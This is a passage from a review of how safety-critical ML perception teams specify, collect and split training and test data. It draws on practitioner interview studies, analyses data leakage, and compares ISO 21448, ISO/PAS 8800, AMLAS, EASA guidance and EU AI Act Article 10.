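In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked on safety-critical ML, eight in industry and two at universities. They asked about training data rather than test data, but a team has to describe the intended conditions for both. They derived 17 challenges in six groups from 194 statements.

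Six of the ten said they lacked requirements on the variety of the data or a way to tell when the data were complete. One, a developer and tester of automatic driving functions, asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another had to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. Another requirement was that images contain a road, but it did not specify what kind.

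K-projection coverage offers one definition of variety. But Heyn and colleagues found that the operational design domain (ODD) sometimes depends on the available data, which could make the coverage figure worthless. If a team defines the ODD to fit its existing recordings, coverage will be high from the start, even if customers later drive in other conditions.

One interviewee could not look inside a network because the supplier would not disclose the details, which would also rule out the neuron-based monitor that Sahu and Carlan used. The same person said that a monitor has to run on the car's limited hardware and that it lowers the share of objects the system correctly detects. SMIRK's monitor also lowered that share.

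Contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview, so the study can't show how common these problems are in the industry. But experienced people at large firms were still asking basic questions about their data.

Engineers at Axis Communications, a Swedish maker of network cameras, had similar questions. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes how four practitioners from the company and a group of researchers drew up and ranked 12 questions about testing ML. "How to test the dataset?" came first. It included how to find wrong labels, judge whether the scenarios are varied enough, and check that the data fall within the ODD.

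The group then looked for answers in 180 published studies. They marked 35 as potentially relevant to the top question and kept five after a closer reading, but Axis could not directly apply any of them. One problem was that Axis works with 100,000 to 10 million images, mostly in full HD, which has about 2,000 times as many pixels as the 32 by 32 images in many research papers. Another team at Axis tried surprise adequacy as a guide to collecting more data but chose a different metric, partly because surprise adequacy took too long to calculate on large datasets.

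The system counts people in places such as shopping centres and isn't safety-critical. If it misses someone in an unusual hat, the hourly total is still about right. The studies also came from surveys published in 2019 and 2020, so the gap may have narrowed. For example, the group found no technique for identifying wrong labels in images, but in 2023 Jöckel and colleagues described software that flags suspicious labels.

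A 2025 consensus study by the National Academies suggests that the broader gap remained. It put better tools for specifying data requirements, and for collecting data to meet them, first on its list of research gaps. The study committee wants developers to analyse both the ODD and how the collected data vary, since either analysis alone can miss something. This is an expert committee's judgement rather than a survey of companies, but it agrees with what the interviewees said.

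### Requirements that fall behind the system

Even a clear specification can go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. Requirements debt is their term for requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated and that someone will have to sort out later, usually at greater cost. (The paper gives the number of companies as 13, but its list of interviewees names 11.)

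Interviewees described several ways this happens. A new camera or laser scanner changes the system's range and resolution, but nobody updates every document that depends on them. A network that only detected objects starts predicting their paths as well, and nobody specifies how accurate the predictions must be. Crash-test programmes add national variations, so one product has to meet several sets of requirements.

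A test dataset can satisfy its specification and still test the wrong thing. Suppose a new camera lets a car react to pedestrians 100 metres away instead of 60, but the specification still asks only for images of pedestrians up to 60 metres away. The dataset would pass a check against the specification, but the team would have no evidence about pedestrians between 60 and 100 metres away.

One ML engineer said that if a new version performs worse in one area, the team has to justify that with an improvement in another, possibly more important area. A team can judge this trade-off only if it records results separately for each condition, as Axis does by scoring each scene individually.

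The accounts of outdated documents are believable, but the study's evidence does not fully support its causal claims. Saeeda and Abraham did not measure requirements debt or compare projects with more and less of it. They argue, for example, that new computing methods make old test results obsolete, but the only remark they quote in support is a prediction that the industry will move from "binaries into quantum in the future".

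### Near-copies in the test data

A test dataset can contain all the right conditions and still give a false result if the training data included nearly identical images. Engineers call this data leakage, and it usually starts when the data is split into training and test sets.

Suppose a car records ten frames a second, and a team randomly assigns 70% of the frames to training and 30% to testing. Most test frames have two neighbours, recorded a tenth of a second earlier and later, and the chance that at least one is in the training data is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. At 50 km/h the car moves 1.4 metres between frames, so neighbouring frames show the same woman in the same red coat. The network can then detect her in the test by recognising the coat from training.

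If the detector finds 99% of pedestrians in scenes it has partly seen before and 90% in new ones, this test will give a miss rate of about 1%, although the rate in new scenes is 10%. Neither adding more frames from the same drives nor adjusting for correlated test frames would correct the error. The adjustment widens the confidence interval but leaves the estimate too low.

Assigning each drive entirely to either the training set or the test set keeps frames from the same drive from appearing in both. If two drives follow the same route, the network can still learn the background, so careful teams also split the data by location. To avoid overlap between the sets, SMIRK's developers kept each video sequence together, and the runway study did not use a random split.

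For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked ten people at one carmaker about the problem. All six who worked directly on data and models had encountered data leakage in their studies, in private projects or at work. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% to 30%, as in the example. Another had found recordings of the same location from opposite directions, which were "semantically the same, but not in image space". In a pilot study, a third person's team had leaked data on purpose because it had too little. The team never released the model.

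The engineers mostly relied on three kinds of check:

- They became suspicious when results were too good, especially in conditions with little training data.
- They used a pretrained network to turn images into lists of features and put images with similar features on the same side of the split.
- They grouped recordings by location, time, weather or lighting.

These checks catch different errors. Comparing images finds near-identical frames but may miss the same street seen from the other end, which GPS data would reveal. One participant recommended an evaluation dataset that nobody may change, collected from entirely different locations.

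Splitting by place can conflict with coverage. If all of a team's fog recordings come from one valley, they must all go to the same side, and either the training data or the test data will contain no fog. The team therefore has to record fog in at least two places before splitting the data, and the collection plan should include this because later processing cannot make up for it. Sahu and Carlan's practice of altering existing images needs similar care, because a training image with artificial fog added is still a near-copy and does not belong in the test dataset.

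Participants who had encountered leakage in industry said their teams had noticed it well before production. This is only mildly reassuring, since participants could not report leaks that went unnoticed. The two system designers and two verification engineers recalled no specific cases from their own work, and they tended to think about whether the data were representative rather than whether the training and test data overlapped. A verification engineer who receives a varied dataset may have no reason to ask where the training images came from.

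### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, the standard the interviewees knew best, gave them little help. It deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in a car. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that it covers how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable but prescribes only a process for software. Another said it did not address whether the data are representative.

A detector can also miss a pedestrian when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers these cases as "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers have to show that the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, which calls for targeted tests, and look for unknown hazardous scenarios, which calls for wide exposure to realistic driving. Babu and colleagues note that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 gives much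 guidance on keeping test data free of contamination.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is much more specific about data. It specifies a separate life cycle for datasets, from requirements and design to verification and maintenance, and a safety analysis of what could be wrong with them. The dataset properties it lists include representativeness, completeness and independence. It is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. Abbaspour and colleagues followed it in the dataset checks they worked through.

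### AMLAS

The most detailed published example of such requirements is AMLAS, the method from the University of York that the SMIRK team followed. It is guidance rather than a standard. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to write data requirements of four kinds and illustrate them with a detector of road signs for British roads:

| Property | What it means | Requirement in the example |
|---|---|---|
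| Relevance | The data match the system and where it will operate | Only signs found on UK roads |
| Completeness | The data include the conditions that matter | Every viable combination of rain, fog, glare and other features |
| Balance | Each class has enough samples | The same number of images for every sign |
| Accuracy | Recording and labelling are good enough | Boxes enclose the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it |

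The images in the example come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that British roads don't have. It then discards surplus images of speed limits, merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class, and generates artificial images of heavy rain because it has too few real ones. Each of these steps is easy to follow and check. But the example doesn't account for Germans driving on the right and the British on the left, so most signs will be on the opposite side of the picture in Britain. A team could meet the written requirement on relevance and still have this problem.

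Balance also conflicts with representativeness, since drivers see far more speed limit signs than wildlife warnings. The verification data, which concentrate on difficult cases, need not be balanced or complete. In the example, the testers add combinations that are hard for human drivers or that have caused problems for earlier systems, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. They also increase artificial fog until the detector no longer meets its requirement, then compare that level with the fog expected in use.

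A team that follows AMLAS and also wants a failure rate therefore has to weight the results or draw a separate random sample.

### Aviation and rail

Aviation rules for machine learning are still being developed. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. The guidance treats the completeness and representativeness of training and verification data as a central challenge. It calls for developers to collect data according to the operational design domain (ODD) and to keep training, validation and test data independent, but it leaves the choice of tools to them. It also states that it is not "definitive or detailed guidance".

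EASA commissioned a two-year study from Airbus Protect and two other organisations to find out which tools might work. Their report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), does not represent the agency's official position. The researchers identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. They tried methods on small practice datasets, then larger ones, and finally data from aviation tasks such as finding damage on aircraft. None of the methods could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed expert interpretation. The researchers concluded that no single method was enough.

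They recommend using the ODD to specify what to collect and the trained model to show where the dataset needs adjusting. Sahu and Carlan likewise use coverage to find gaps and the component's performance to judge the new data. The aviation study supports this as a sensible way to organise the work, but it did not test whether the resulting datasets expose more faults than random ones.

Binding rules will take longer. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. As of September, it had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal would adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, the agency had also issued a new version of its guidance, which covers more advanced automation.

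The industry's own standard has also been slow to appear. SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. An August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in June 2026 EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

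Railway researchers are still working out how to compare components, with benchmarks such as RAIL-BENCH, so railways are at an earlier stage in this respect.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's data requirements will legally bind developers, unlike guidance. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also consider where the data came from, look for biases, and identify gaps and ways to fill them. The Act doesn't specify how large a gap may be or how many images would fill it.

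Article 10 will apply to cars, trains and aircraft only indirectly, through the rules for each sector. In aviation, for example, EASA presents its proposed regulations as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some other new rules, which did not include Article 10, took effect on 2 December 2026, the date given in *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) by the European research project THEMIS 5.0.

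### Where the documents agree

| | Representative or targeted data | Numerical thresholds | Independent test data | Procedure for collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Both | Developers set their own | Little guidance | Kinds of test, but no collection plan |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both | Developers set their own | Yes | A life cycle for datasets |
| AMLAS | Relevant data for development, difficult data for verification | Only in examples | Yes, under independent management | Define requirements, generate data, validate them and write the argument |
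| EASA guidance | Representative of the ODD, including rare cases | No general figure | Yes | Main steps, with a free choice of methods |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Representative | None | The Act defines test data as serving an independent evaluation | Developers must manage collection, but by no set method |

None of the documents sets a general threshold, which is reasonable because a limit for a tram at walking pace would make no sense for a car on a motorway. Each team therefore has to derive its own figures, which is easy to get wrong. In the AMLAS example, the detector must find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Paterson and colleagues turn this and two other requirements into one target, an average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision is the detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall, from zero to 100%. A detector that finds only 90% of the signs but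 raises no false alarms scores 0.90 and passes, although it misses twice as many as the original requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues do say that developers must show that the target satisfies all three requirements, a check that the 0.90 target would fail.

The broad agreement on independent test data and on a link to the ODD shows what specialists regard as good practice. But the documents influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate findings would be. AMLAS, for example, has informed guidance for the car industry. None of the documents reports that teams who follow it release safer components than teams who don't. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to compare similar projects and count the dangerous failures that appeared after testing.

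The requirement for independent test data needs such a study least, because simple arithmetic shows why a detector looks better than it is when its training and test data overlap. The case for balanced data is less direct. Including equal numbers of each road sign may help in training, but whether it helps a tester find dangerous faults depends on where those faults are.

### Whether anyone says how to collect the data

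In 2024, Sahu and Carlan justified their process partly by arguing that standards gave no practical guidance on collecting test data. That claim was slightly too broad if "standards" includes guidance such as AMLAS, which the SMIRK team had already used to plan a dataset. Since then, ISO/PAS 8800 has added a life cycle for datasets, and European regulators have proposed rules for aviation. A team starting today can find out which documents to write, which properties to check and who should not have access to the verification data.

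The guidance gives developers much less help with deciding what to photograph next, how many images to take and when to stop. AMLAS helps most with the first, by directing testers to extreme conditions and known trouble spots. The criticism still holds for the other two. The aviation researchers found no method that measures completeness on its own, and a year after Sahu and Carlan's paper, the National Academies were still asking for tools that use a specification to drive collection.

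Sahu and Carlan's process fills only part of this gap, because it also leaves the target values to the team. The team can calculate some of these values from its own safety requirements. If a detector may miss at most 1% of pedestrians at night, the team needs 299 independent night scenes without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets this limit. The developer who asked about darkness would then have a minimum number of scenes, but would still need to decide which streets, clothes and weather to include.
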